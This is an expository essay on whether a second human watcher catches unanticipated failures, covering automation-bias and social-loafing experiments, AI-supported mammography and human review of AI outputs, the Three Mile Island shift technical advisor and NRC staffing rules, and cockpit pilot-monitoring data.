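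The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Having a second person made no significant difference to how often participants missed the events or followed the wrong instructions. In the journal version, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that teams and people working alone were equally likely to miss events the aid had not announced.

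This is a poor result for the pairs. Averaged over all conditions, participants missed 1.85 of the six silent events, or about 31%. Two independent watchers who each missed 31% would both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six events. A gap that large would have been easy to detect with 48 crews of each kind.

The experiment does not show whether loafing was the cause, because it recorded what the crews missed but not who had looked at which gauge. The co-pilots also had sums to do, and Parasuraman and colleagues had already shown how much monitoring suffers when people have other work. The co-pilots may have been too busy to watch the gauges.

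Skitka also tried to make people more careful. Participants trained about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify every instruction, or showing the word "Verify" on the screen, did not reliably help. None of these measures reduced the number of silent events that people missed. One likely reason is that an instruction prompts a person to check something, but when the aid gives no instruction, the person has to keep looking without a prompt. Many unanticipated failures are silent too.

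### The Berlin experiments

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin built a task that records each person's checks as well as the result. It imitates the control room of a chemical plant. The participant does mental arithmetic to order chemicals and opens and closes valves to change the coolant. Meanwhile, an automated system reports the state of one reaction chamber after another, along with its planned action. To verify a report, the participant must click two buttons that reveal the raw readings, such as temperature and pressure, so every check is recorded.

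*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a 2007 study by Domeinski and colleagues in which people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less, and were more likely to miss failures, than people who believed they were alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same with 46 participants, who were more likely to miss unexpected automation failures if they shared the task.

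These results showed that individuals loafed when they worked in pairs. They did not show that pairs were useless, because two people who each check less may still check more together than one person alone. The people working alone had already checked almost everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared pairs with individuals directly by randomly assigning 36 people, nearly all students, to work alone or with a partner. Partners met at the start and then sat at neighbouring desks separated by a partition. The experimenters told them not to talk and said that only the team's performance would count. If either partner caught an error, the trial would count as correct for both, but the other would not receive an alert.

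The session lasted about 48 minutes and contained 144 reports to check. The experimenters counted a report as fully checked if the participant opened both readings, and as checked by the pair if at least one partner opened both.

| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| The two partners together | 125.00 | 87% |
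| Calculated: two independent people at the solo rate | 137 | 95% |
| Calculated: two independent people at the rate of those with a partner | 119 | 83% |

A person working alone left 22% of the reports unchecked. If two people each skipped reports at that rate independently, both would skip about 4.9% of them, so the pair would cover about 137 reports. The actual pairs covered 12 fewer because each partner checked fewer reports than a person working alone. The partners did not tend to skip the same reports, since pairs covered slightly more than two independent people would at the partners' lower rate of checking.

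The difference between 125 and 112.28 was not statistically significant. If pairs were no better than individuals, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can "fully compensate" the expected gain in reliability, but their data do not support so strong a claim. If the two groups were of equal size, there were only nine pairs, and so small a sample could easily fail to detect a real gain. Taken at face value, the averages mean that a second person cut the number of unchecked reports by 40%, from about 32 to 19.

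The change over time is better evidence for their concern. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, perhaps because practice made the other tasks easier, while people with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs had a clear lead in roughly the first eight minutes, but it nearly disappeared for most of the rest of the session. The experiment lasted 48 minutes, which is too short to tell whether the decline would continue over a working shift ten times as long.

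The automation in this experiment never failed, because the experimenters wanted participants to trust it. They could therefore measure whether people checked the readings, but not whether they would notice a failure. A person who opens both readings may still overlook that one is wrong.

### Individual feedback

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than individuals.

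That is less strange than it sounds, because a second person adds little if each finds a quarter fewer failures than they would alone. Suppose a person alone finds 80% of failures, and each member of a pair finds 60%. If the two work independently, they will together find 84%. The gain of four percentage points would be hard to detect in an experiment of ordinary size, and the drop in each person's performance would have removed most of the benefit of the second person.

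Cymek told another group of partners to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. These partners each checked the automation and found failures about as well as people working alone, and the pairs now had an advantage. Manzey and colleagues had similarly found in 2013 that the prospect of individual tracking reduced loafing. The remedy is simple, since participants only had to expect the feedback, and the improvement suggests that they had been able to do the work all along.

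An organisation that wants to copy this needs something to give feedback on. In the Berlin task, the experimenters knew which two readings verified each report and when the automation had failed. Nobody knows this in advance for an unanticipated failure. A supervisor can still record how often each officer takes a depth sounding or compares two receivers, and tell the officer the result. This would have helped on the Royal Majesty, but it would help less where nobody knows which readings matter.

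### Checking after someone else

Often the second watcher checks work that a first watcher has already passed. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

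This behaviour is somewhat reasonable, because the second checker's effort makes a difference only when the first checker has made a mistake. If the first checker is very good, checking again gains little. But the organisation hired the second checker to catch those few mistakes.

The 2023 experiment used a robot as the first inspector. Forty-two students inspected 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record where each student looked and for how long. About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm seemed to have already marked the defects, but the experimenters had supplied the marks and the robot only moved as if it were inspecting.

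The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five. Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, while students working after the robot found 3.30. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without really seeing them. If so, a record of where people looked would not have revealed the problem, and feedback based on such a record might not fix it.

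The statistical evidence is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, in which people worked with a human or robot partner to fill gift bags, had found no loss of performance.

Loafing is only one possible explanation, and the rarity of unmarked defects is another. The students who worked alone found about 19 defects in every 80 pictures throughout the session. The students with the robot had no unmarked defects in their first 240 pictures and five in the last 80. The vigilance research shows that people report a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, and this would happen even to someone who felt no less responsible. The cause may not matter much to an employer, because any reliable first checker leaves few errors for the second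 to find.

The robot and a student together still found far more defects than a student alone. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and the average student added three more, for a total of about 98%, while students working alone found about 80%. However, students working with the robot were less thorough in checking for defects it had missed. Had they been as attentive as students working alone, they would have overlooked about 0.8 of the five defects the robot missed, but they overlooked 1.7.

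### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for pairing a person with a machine comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the other, AI software read the images first and helped decide how many radiologists would also read them.

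The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had a single human reader. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images for the radiologists. The arrangement cut their reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

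Gommers and colleagues found that AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for screening by two radiologists. Sensitivity is the share of cancers caught at screening, out of all those found either then or before the next round. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups. Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers (those found between rounds) in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase in interval cancers with AI.

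These figures imply that AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden until the next screening round or later, rather than becoming interval cancers. Finding them early may still help the women concerned.

For most women in the AI group, one radiologist and a program replaced two radiologists, and screening found more cancers. A likely explanation is that software and radiologists miss different cancers, which makes a second reader valuable. The program also selected the images that most needed a second radiologist.

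The trial tested how well people and software find cancer, which radiologists train for years to recognise and which biopsies and later diagnoses can confirm. It did not test whether anyone would notice the software going wrong. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and the software begins to give low scores to one kind of tumour. The low score sends the examination to one radiologist instead of two, and the software leaves the tumour unmarked. The same fault would then remove one human reader and mislead the other. The standard procedure uses two human readers and does not depend on a score.

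Experiments give reason to doubt that the remaining radiologist would see the tumour. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, cites an experiment in which radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly with good AI suggestions, but only 20% to 46% with wrong ones. The effect depends on experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans, on some of which AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The experiment had only three readers at each level of experience, and it tested false alarms, which are easier to question than a missing mark.

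Experience helps people less in noticing things they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and about 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had inserted.

The trial's researchers did monitor the software's overall performance. Partway through, they compared the two groups among the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group against 5.1 in the group screened without it, which showed that detection had not declined. A comparison like this could reveal a fault in the software that no radiologist had recognised. But it requires a group screened without the AI, and a clinic that adopts the new procedure for everyone no longer has one. The clinic can still count interval cancers, but those take up to two years to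 appear.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human readers independent by having two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, a conference of doctors discussed the case even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading. A fault that made the AI miss tumours would remove its extra detections but would not affect either radiologist's reading. However, the radiologists have as much to read as before.

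### People overseeing AI

Combining people with AI does not always work as well as it did in mammography. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on how to test AI agents before companies use them, cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The paper therefore proposes measuring how often a human reviewer succeeds, instead of assuming that review helps. A company can do this by giving reviewers cases with known answers. The measured rate will apply to the kinds of mistake in those cases.

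*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People without help did worse than the AI on every requirement. People with the AI's help did better than it on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes, although they accepted some that people without help would have avoided. The reviewers had a list of requirements, so they knew what to look for.

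*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a less favourable result on harder questions. The experimenters picked 122 questions on which confidence was low, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the AI's two leading answers made people much more accurate when it was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. Their accuracy was close to that of people without help, whether the AI was right or wrong.

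Those participants worked as individuals. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people played a quiz with two AI advisers and could change their answer after seeing the advice. The teams handled most of the advice sensibly. When they had started with the right answer, bad advice misled them in only 1.7% of cases, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Teams also found it hard to give up a wrong answer that one AI had agreed with. When the other AI gave the right answer, they failed to adopt it 64.5% of the time.

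The teams treated agreement between the AIs as evidence, which is reasonable if the AIs make mistakes independently. But two models that share a weakness can agree even when both are wrong, as the chart and the radar map did on the Royal Majesty. Skill at answering the quiz questions did not predict skill at using the AIs. The experiment did not compare teams with single players under the same conditions, so it cannot show how much each additional person helped to catch the AIs' mistakes.

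## Three Mile Island and the creation of a post for noticing the unexpected

The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 led the American nuclear industry to change how it watched for problems. Experiments comparing one watcher with two cannot show how an industry responds after its watchers miss something serious. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to add a person to each shift who would not operate the controls but would help the crew make sense of abnormal events. New procedures, reporting rules and two new organisations followed.

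### How the crew missed the leak

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Less heat left the reactor, so its cooling water expanded and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

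The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The crew took it to mean that the valve was shut. Designers had foreseen that the valve might stick, since they had fitted a second one, called a block valve, to close off the same pipe. This failure still counts as unanticipated because the crew had no working detector to show them when to use the block valve.

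The water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that holds water under a cushion of steam, also misled the operators. No gauge measured how much water was in the reactor itself, so they inferred it from the pressurizer level. This normally works, but the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Within about five minutes, they sharply cut the flow from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically to supply water the reactor needed.

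More than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Operators were also used to seeing alarms lit, and one shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 lit. The Commission also learned that a maintenance tag hid one of the lights for the emergency feedwater valves, and found that nobody systematically checked the state of the plant when shifts changed.

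Other evidence of the leak was available. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and operators were used to high temperatures there. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel, where the crew could not easily see them.

At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed the block valve and stopped the leak, which had gone undetected for about two hours and twenty minutes. Accounts usually credit Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had just come in for the next shift. Even then nobody in the room understood how much water the reactor had lost, and roughly half of its core melted.

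Mehler had not spent the night with the crew's explanation of the readings, and he took seriously a temperature reading they had dismissed. He caught a problem that the people before him had missed, which none of the officers taking over a watch on the Royal Majesty did. This is one case, but it suggests why the NRC might have wanted someone on the shift who stood back from the controls.

### The warning that stopped at the manufacturer

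Another crew had already met almost the same failure. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* is a first-hand account by Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio when it happened there on 24 September 1977. A loss of feedwater raised the pressure, and the relief valve stuck open. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators stopped the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so there was little heat to remove, and the core was undamaged.

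Babcock & Wilcox had made both reactors. Devanney's *A Little Background* traces the warning inside the company. Joe Kelly, who worked in Engineering, circulated a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company tell its customers about the danger. A separate department, Nuclear Services, trained operators and wrote their procedures. Frank Walters of Nuclear Services replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out well. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who headed the work on emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo, warning that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core.

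Nuclear Services worried that keeping the pumps running might fill the system completely and damage it. In August 1978 its head, Don Hallman, put the question to another manager, Bruce Karrasch. The company had still not settled it when the accident happened, and had sent no new instructions to Three Mile Island.

Kelly had noticed the danger almost 17 months before the accident, and Dunn 13 months before. Their warning stopped between the department that understood the physics and the one that wrote to customers. Devanney sees this as something of a turf war. Nuclear Services may also have had an honest technical doubt about the remedy, but that was a poor reason not to tell operators about the event.

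The warning could also have come through the NRC, which knew about Davis-Besse too. The President's Commission found that the agency was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not paid enough attention to overall safety. Staff labelled problems that affected a number of plants "generic" and could then finish licensing an individual plant without resolving them, so shared problems were easier to postpone than problems at a single plant. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately worked out that the pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox in 1978 but did not lead to new instructions either.

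### Who was to notice what

The shift technical advisor was the quickest remedy. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), a paper to the commissioners from the NRC's chief of staff operations, traces the post's history. By 1 January 1980, each plant had to have an advisor on duty with a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and specific training in accidents and the plant's behavior in abnormal conditions. During an abnormal event, the advisor reported to the shift supervisor and recommended what to do, but was to have no responsibility "for manipulation of controls or command of operations".

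The advisor's particular task was to notice when the crew's explanation did not fit the evidence. At Three Mile Island, a person with no other duties might have asked how the pressure could keep falling while the system seemed to be filling with water. The post separated this checking from the work of running the plant, and the earlier experiments on monitoring suggest that the separation is useful. But the advisor and the crew might each leave some of the checking to the other.

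Procedures keyed to symptoms attack the same problem without relying on anyone to guess the cause. Under the older kind, operators first decided which event they faced, such as a leak or a loss of feedwater, and then followed the instructions for it. A wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. A symptom-based procedure starts from the readings and tells operators how to restore whatever the plant needs to stay safe, such as cooling for the core. One useful symptom is the margin to boiling:

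margin = boiling temperature at the present pressure − measured water temperature

The subcooling margin is how far the reactor's cooling water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. If the margin is close to zero, the water is at or near boiling, regardless of the pressurizer level. The crew at Three Mile Island had gauges for both pressure and temperature, and after the accident the NRC required plants to display the margin itself. Procedures based on symptoms like a low margin can deal with a cause that nobody has imagined, provided that it produces a symptom somebody has listed and the instruments measure that symptom correctly. The shift technical advisor, a post created after the accident, could in principle question the instruments as well.

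Neither remedy would have told Three Mile Island's operators about the 1977 event at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Compulsory event reports were meant to spread such news. Since 1984, 10 CFR 50.73 has required plants to report specified kinds of event to the NRC, including ones that ended harmlessly. Plants had filed reports before then, and the NRC had known about the Davis-Besse event in 1977. It was harder to make sure that somebody read the reports from all the plants together and had time to look for a pattern.

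The NRC gave the task of noticing unexpected failures to a new Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, with Michelson as its first director. The office did not license plants, so it had less reason to set a shared problem aside to finish a licence. It could recognise that three minor faults at three plants had the same cause, which an advisor at a single plant could not do. Its evidence arrived weeks after an event, so it could not help a crew during an accident. The NRC dissolved the office in 1999 and divided its work among other offices.

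The industry set up its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced people into plants to compare how they are run, and passes lessons from one company to another. It can notice bad habits that never produce a reportable event, such as working in a control room where 52 alarms are always lit. It also accredits training programmes, which Doane records the NRC endorsed in 1985. INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential, which may encourage frankness but prevents outsiders from judging how much INPO catches.

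### The dispute over a combined role

The NRC originally meant plants to have the advisor only until they had better-qualified supervisors and better control rooms, but Doane notes that the agency never specified how much better. In 1985 it let plants either keep a dedicated advisor or give the job to a licensed senior operator already on the shift, if that person had the advisor's training and suitable technical qualifications. The commissioners preferred the combined role, ideally held by the shift manager.

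If the advisor is also the supervisor, the advisor shares any misreading the supervisor makes and cannot check it independently. Some independence can remain when the shift manager holds the combined role and another senior operator directs the control room, provided the manager actually stands back during an emergency.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts that advises the NRC, was divided over whether to combine the roles, as its exchange of letters with the NRC staff (1984) shows. The committee as a whole endorsed combining them, partly because posts requiring better qualifications and carrying more status should attract better people. Jesse Ebersole dissented. He accepted that some new advisors were so inexperienced that they might do more harm than good, and suggested that this may have prompted the idea of combining the roles. But he compared the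 advisor to a third crew member in an airliner's cockpit, whose "diverse" perspective, he believed, would have prevented the Air Florida crash in Washington in 1982.

Harold Lewis wanted the roles combined and complained that the committee no longer mentioned its earlier preference for this. David Ward, another member, wanted eventually to abolish the advisor's post and require supervisors to have engineering degrees. He thought it better for one person to have both the technical understanding and the authority to act than for a second engineer to be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. For deeper questions, he would have relied on a group of engineers at the site who were always on call.

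When the staff checked Ebersole's analogy, the official who had led the Air Florida investigation said a third crew member would not have prevented the crash. A presidential task force had also concluded in 1981 that safety did not justify adding a third person to the cockpit. This weakens the analogy but does not settle the question about reactors. An airliner crew has seconds or minutes to recognise some failures, while the crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours in which a person with a different explanation could have spoken up.

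The staff conceded that a senior operator who also served as the advisor would find it harder to have a diverse perspective. They expected operating experience and the crew's greater acceptance of a colleague to make up for this. Acceptance matters because advice is of little use if the supervisor ignores it. But a person may win acceptance partly by thinking like the rest of the crew, which is the loss of diverse perspective that Ebersole feared.

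### What inspections found

In 1989 the commissioners called the advisor a worthwhile addition that gave crews an independent ability to assess accidents. Inspections soon raised doubts about how independent the advisor was in practice. The NRC's *Issue 175*, its file on shift staffing, reports that in 1993 the advisor was only on call at 20 of the 79 sites with a dedicated post. NRC staff doubted that someone who was not following the shift would know the state of the plant well enough. Some plants also made the advisor lead the fire brigade or handle communications during an emergency.

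These extra duties could occupy the advisor when the crew most needed someone to ask whether the readings made sense, because a fire can damage cables and instruments. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991) warned plants about understaffed shifts after a hydrogen fire at Maine Yankee, where the fire brigade competed with other tasks for people even though some staff from another shift were on hand. The following year, however, Partlow (1992), an NRC official, wrote to a plant that used its advisor as fire brigade leader that the agency planned no further action pending a general review.

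The office for operating data helped reveal the problem. In one report, it questioned whether advisors could assess an accident while doing other jobs, and in several reviews of individual events it found crews with overburdened members. But in an industry survey of 113 licensees, all 110 that replied judged their staffing adequate when they compared it with two recent incidents.

Researchers then visited seven plants and walked through accidents with their staff. They found that the plants had no systematic method for deciding how many people a shift needed. Staff at plants with similar reactors made very different decisions in the same scenario. The NRC sent the findings to the industry but judged that it had too little evidence to justify new general requirements, and closed the issue.

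The inspectors recorded where advisors were and what other duties they had, which is good evidence that some could not have done the job as intended. The inspectors did not measure how often an advisor noticed something the crew had missed, or compare dedicated advisors with those who also had another role. The NRC continued to support the post mainly on the basis of professional judgement.

### A reactor designed to do without an advisor

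NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, proposed in 2020 to run up to 12 of them from one control room with three licensed operators and no advisor. The NRC staff agreed. Doane's paper gives the staff's reasons and is the most detailed official case for dropping the post.

Much of the argument is that a crew facing something outside its training would have time to telephone an engineer. In the accidents that NuScale's design must withstand, automatic actions keep each reactor safe for at least 72 hours without help from an operator. The analysis of rarer and more severe accidents found only two important operator actions, neither of them urgent. The delay of two hours and twenty minutes that did so much damage at Three Mile Island might therefore do no harm in such a plant.

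Automation also takes over part of the advisor's work. In an older control room, the advisor often has to combine several readings to decide whether the core is still being cooled. NuScale's displays do this continuously and direct operators to the relevant procedure. A second senior operator can advise the supervisor. In simulator tests, crews of three noticed and handled difficult events without an advisor, and their workload stayed acceptable.

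The case is strong for failures that resemble those in the analysis and tests, but weaker for unanticipated ones. The 72 hours come from calculations about accidents that engineers have thought of, even if the calculations also assumed some equipment failures. The automated displays monitor a fixed list of safety functions through the plant's own sensors. The second senior operator has the same training as the supervisor and works at an operator's station, so the two may well misread a strange event in the same way.

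NuScale also found that most of the advisor's tasks duplicated the supervisor's, and treated this as a reason to remove them. Some of that duplication may have been useful redundancy. The staff also relied on the Commission's 1985 definition of accident assessment, which covers only immediate actions during an event. Since a NuScale plant needs no such actions, they concluded that this part of the policy did not apply. The definition leaves out the slower work of realising that everyone has misidentified the event.

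### The new rules for reactors

On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed 10 CFR Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes, issued while the agency was revising its regulations wholesale under a 2025 order from President Trump.

Part 53 has no shift technical advisor. Its section on staff, the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, instead requires each plant to explain how "engineering expertise" will be available in all plant conditions if the crew meets a situation "not covered by procedures or training". The expert needs a technical degree or a professional engineer's licence, and must know the plant. The section also echoes 1979 by requiring control rooms to directly indicate whether important relief valves are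 open or closed, and each plant to have a programme for learning from operating experience.

The *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) tells NRC reviewers how to judge these arrangements. The engineer may be off site if the same displays, or similar data, are available there. A response within ten minutes is acceptable. One engineer may cover several plants of the same or similar design if the company has shown that the workload is manageable. A senior operator on the shift may also fill the role.

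| Arrangement | Who supplies the engineering judgement | Where that person is | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated advisor, from 1980 | A person with a degree or equivalent and accident training | On duty at the plant; merely on call at some sites by 1993 | No controls or command, though some plants added emergency duties |
| Combined role, from 1985 | A licensed senior operator with technical qualifications | On the shift | A senior operator's normal duties |
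| NuScale, 2021 | A second senior operator, who needs no degree, and engineers who can be called | Control room; elsewhere | The senior operator also works an operator's station |
| Part 53, 2026 | A person with a degree or professional licence | On or off site | May cover several plants or belong to the crew |

The NRC's reason for the change is that it expects plants licensed under Part 53 to depend more on automation and on passive safety features, which work without pumps or operators. It also expects few, if any, of their operators' actions to have much effect on risk. A plant that stays safe by itself gains less from a permanent advisor, and a fixed staffing rule could make it employ people it does not need. Sharing an engineer among several similar plants might even help, because the engineer could recognise an event at one plant that had already happened at another, a connection nobody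 made between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

The duty is weak because it begins only if the crew encounters a situation that its procedures do not cover, and the crew must first realise that this has happened. At Three Mile Island the operators thought that they understood the water level and were doing as they had learned. They might not have called an engineer, or might have described the problem as too much water. The guidance partly addresses this by asking engineers to keep up with the state of the plant, including equipment that is out of service, and to attend important shift handovers or read the same information. But it lets the company propose how often they check, and it does not require anyone to watch continuously with no other work.

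The guidance also warns that a senior operator who works the controls can lose sight of "the big picture", yet it allows that operator to be the engineering expert. Its rules on independence are stricter for communications, where each plant needs a main and a backup link to the engineer, different enough that one event is unlikely to disable both.

People who commented on the draft rule disagreed widely about staffing. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted every plant to have one manager physically present on shift with authority over all its work. He argued that a senior operator would be too busy with the reactor to do this. The NRC (2026) rejected the requirement as too restrictive for the variety of plants it expects. Keller's company also complained that the draft focused too much on reactor operators and took too little account of automation. The agency answered that what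 matters is whether safe operation relies on an operator, however automated the plant is.

New York State accepted that the approach could allow smaller crews if other measures kept the plant safe, but objected that separate staffing plans for each plant would be hard for states and the public to follow. The NRC replied that approved plans would be public and organised similarly. Even so, an outsider will have to read each plan to learn who is responsible for noticing something strange and whether that person has time to do it.

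Doane wrote in 2021 that older plants still had advisors, either in a separate post or in one combined with a senior operator's. The NRC originally imposed the post through orders to individual plants, and many plants also wrote it into their operating conditions. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for existing and new plants. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the overhaul is meant to remove outdated requirements and base regulation more on risk.

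The NRC is also narrowing the work of the committee where Ebersole objected. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on new kinds of reactor, emerging safety issues and other matters important to safety. The committee's chairman supports the change, which should leave its members more time for designs nobody has operated. But the relief valve at Davis-Besse was ordinary equipment, and under the new rule someone would have to recognise a similar fault as an emerging issue before the committee reviewed it.

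## The two-pilot cockpit and the Boeing 737 MAX

The NRC could argue over whether a reactor needed a separate person to question the crew's explanation. Most airliners carry only two pilots, so airlines have to assign that role within the crew. One pilot flies while the other monitors.

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it expected pilots to recognise and counter a fault in new software within seconds, but it never tested pilots on the fault together with the warnings that would accompany it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

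### What the second pilot has to watch

One pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The other, called the pilot monitoring, checks that path, the aircraft's systems and the actions of the pilot flying. Captains and first officers often swap these roles between flights.

The current US guidance on the pilots' roles is the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). Under this guidance, the pilot monitoring should track where the aircraft is going, its speed and height, the state of its systems and the instructions from air traffic control. A given nose angle and engine power should produce a known result, which the pilot can compare with what the aircraft is doing. Pilots should also consider that the displays may be wrong, and look for other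 evidence.

The Royal Majesty's officers had no instruction as explicit as this last one. Such an instruction can help with a failure that nobody foresaw, because a pilot can doubt a display without knowing what might have gone wrong with it.

The guidance also covers what to do after noticing a problem. If the aircraft is slightly too high as it approaches the runway, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", and the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and correct the height. If the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges, the airline's procedures may have the pilot monitoring say "I have control, going around", take over and abandon the landing. By contrast, a shift technical advisor at a nuclear plant could only make recommendations.

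The FAA acknowledges that people find it hard to stay vigilant and that pilots often don't know when their monitoring has slipped. Airline rules can make monitoring harder. One airline required a pilot to make an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when new radio frequencies and altitude clearances were likely. It dropped the rule after realising that the announcement distracted one pilot at a bad moment.

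### What crews caught on 60 flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, measured how well these two safeguards work on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from written procedures he could see, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Pilots do so many things on each flight that this was probably well under 1% of their opportunities to deviate.

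| Kind of deviation | Number observed | Share the crew caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

Dismukes and Berman call the overall figure disquieting. The figure for monitoring is low partly because of how the work is divided. When the pilot monitoring skips a check, the only other person who can notice is the pilot flying, who is busy flying the plane.

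Many of the lapses had ordinary explanations. Pilots made the "1,000 feet to go" call late or omitted it 140 times. The call is due shortly before the aircraft levels off, when a reliable chime also sounds, so pilots tend to let the chime prompt them. But the chime may not sound if someone has set the automation wrongly. Pilots also skipped 113 required verifications, and crews caught only one of these omissions. Switches are nearly always in the right position, so a pilot may look at one and see what they expect. Failing to check carefully usually has no consequences, so pilots get no sign that the habit is weakening.

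Captains also caught more of the other pilot's deviations when monitoring (27.9%) than first officers did (12.1%). In earlier simulator studies, first officers tended to hint at a captain's error, while captains gave commands. Pilots of both ranks most often explained their silence by saying they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention. The observer could not tell when a pilot noticed an error and said nothing, so the 18% understates how much pilots noticed. It may still be a fair measure of how much protection the second pilot gave.

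A monitoring pilot's silence is more worrying when the error is serious. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point, for example because the aircraft was too fast or too high. Eight crews continued below the height at which their airline required them to abandon an unstable approach, and the pilots monitoring had left out mandatory callouts.

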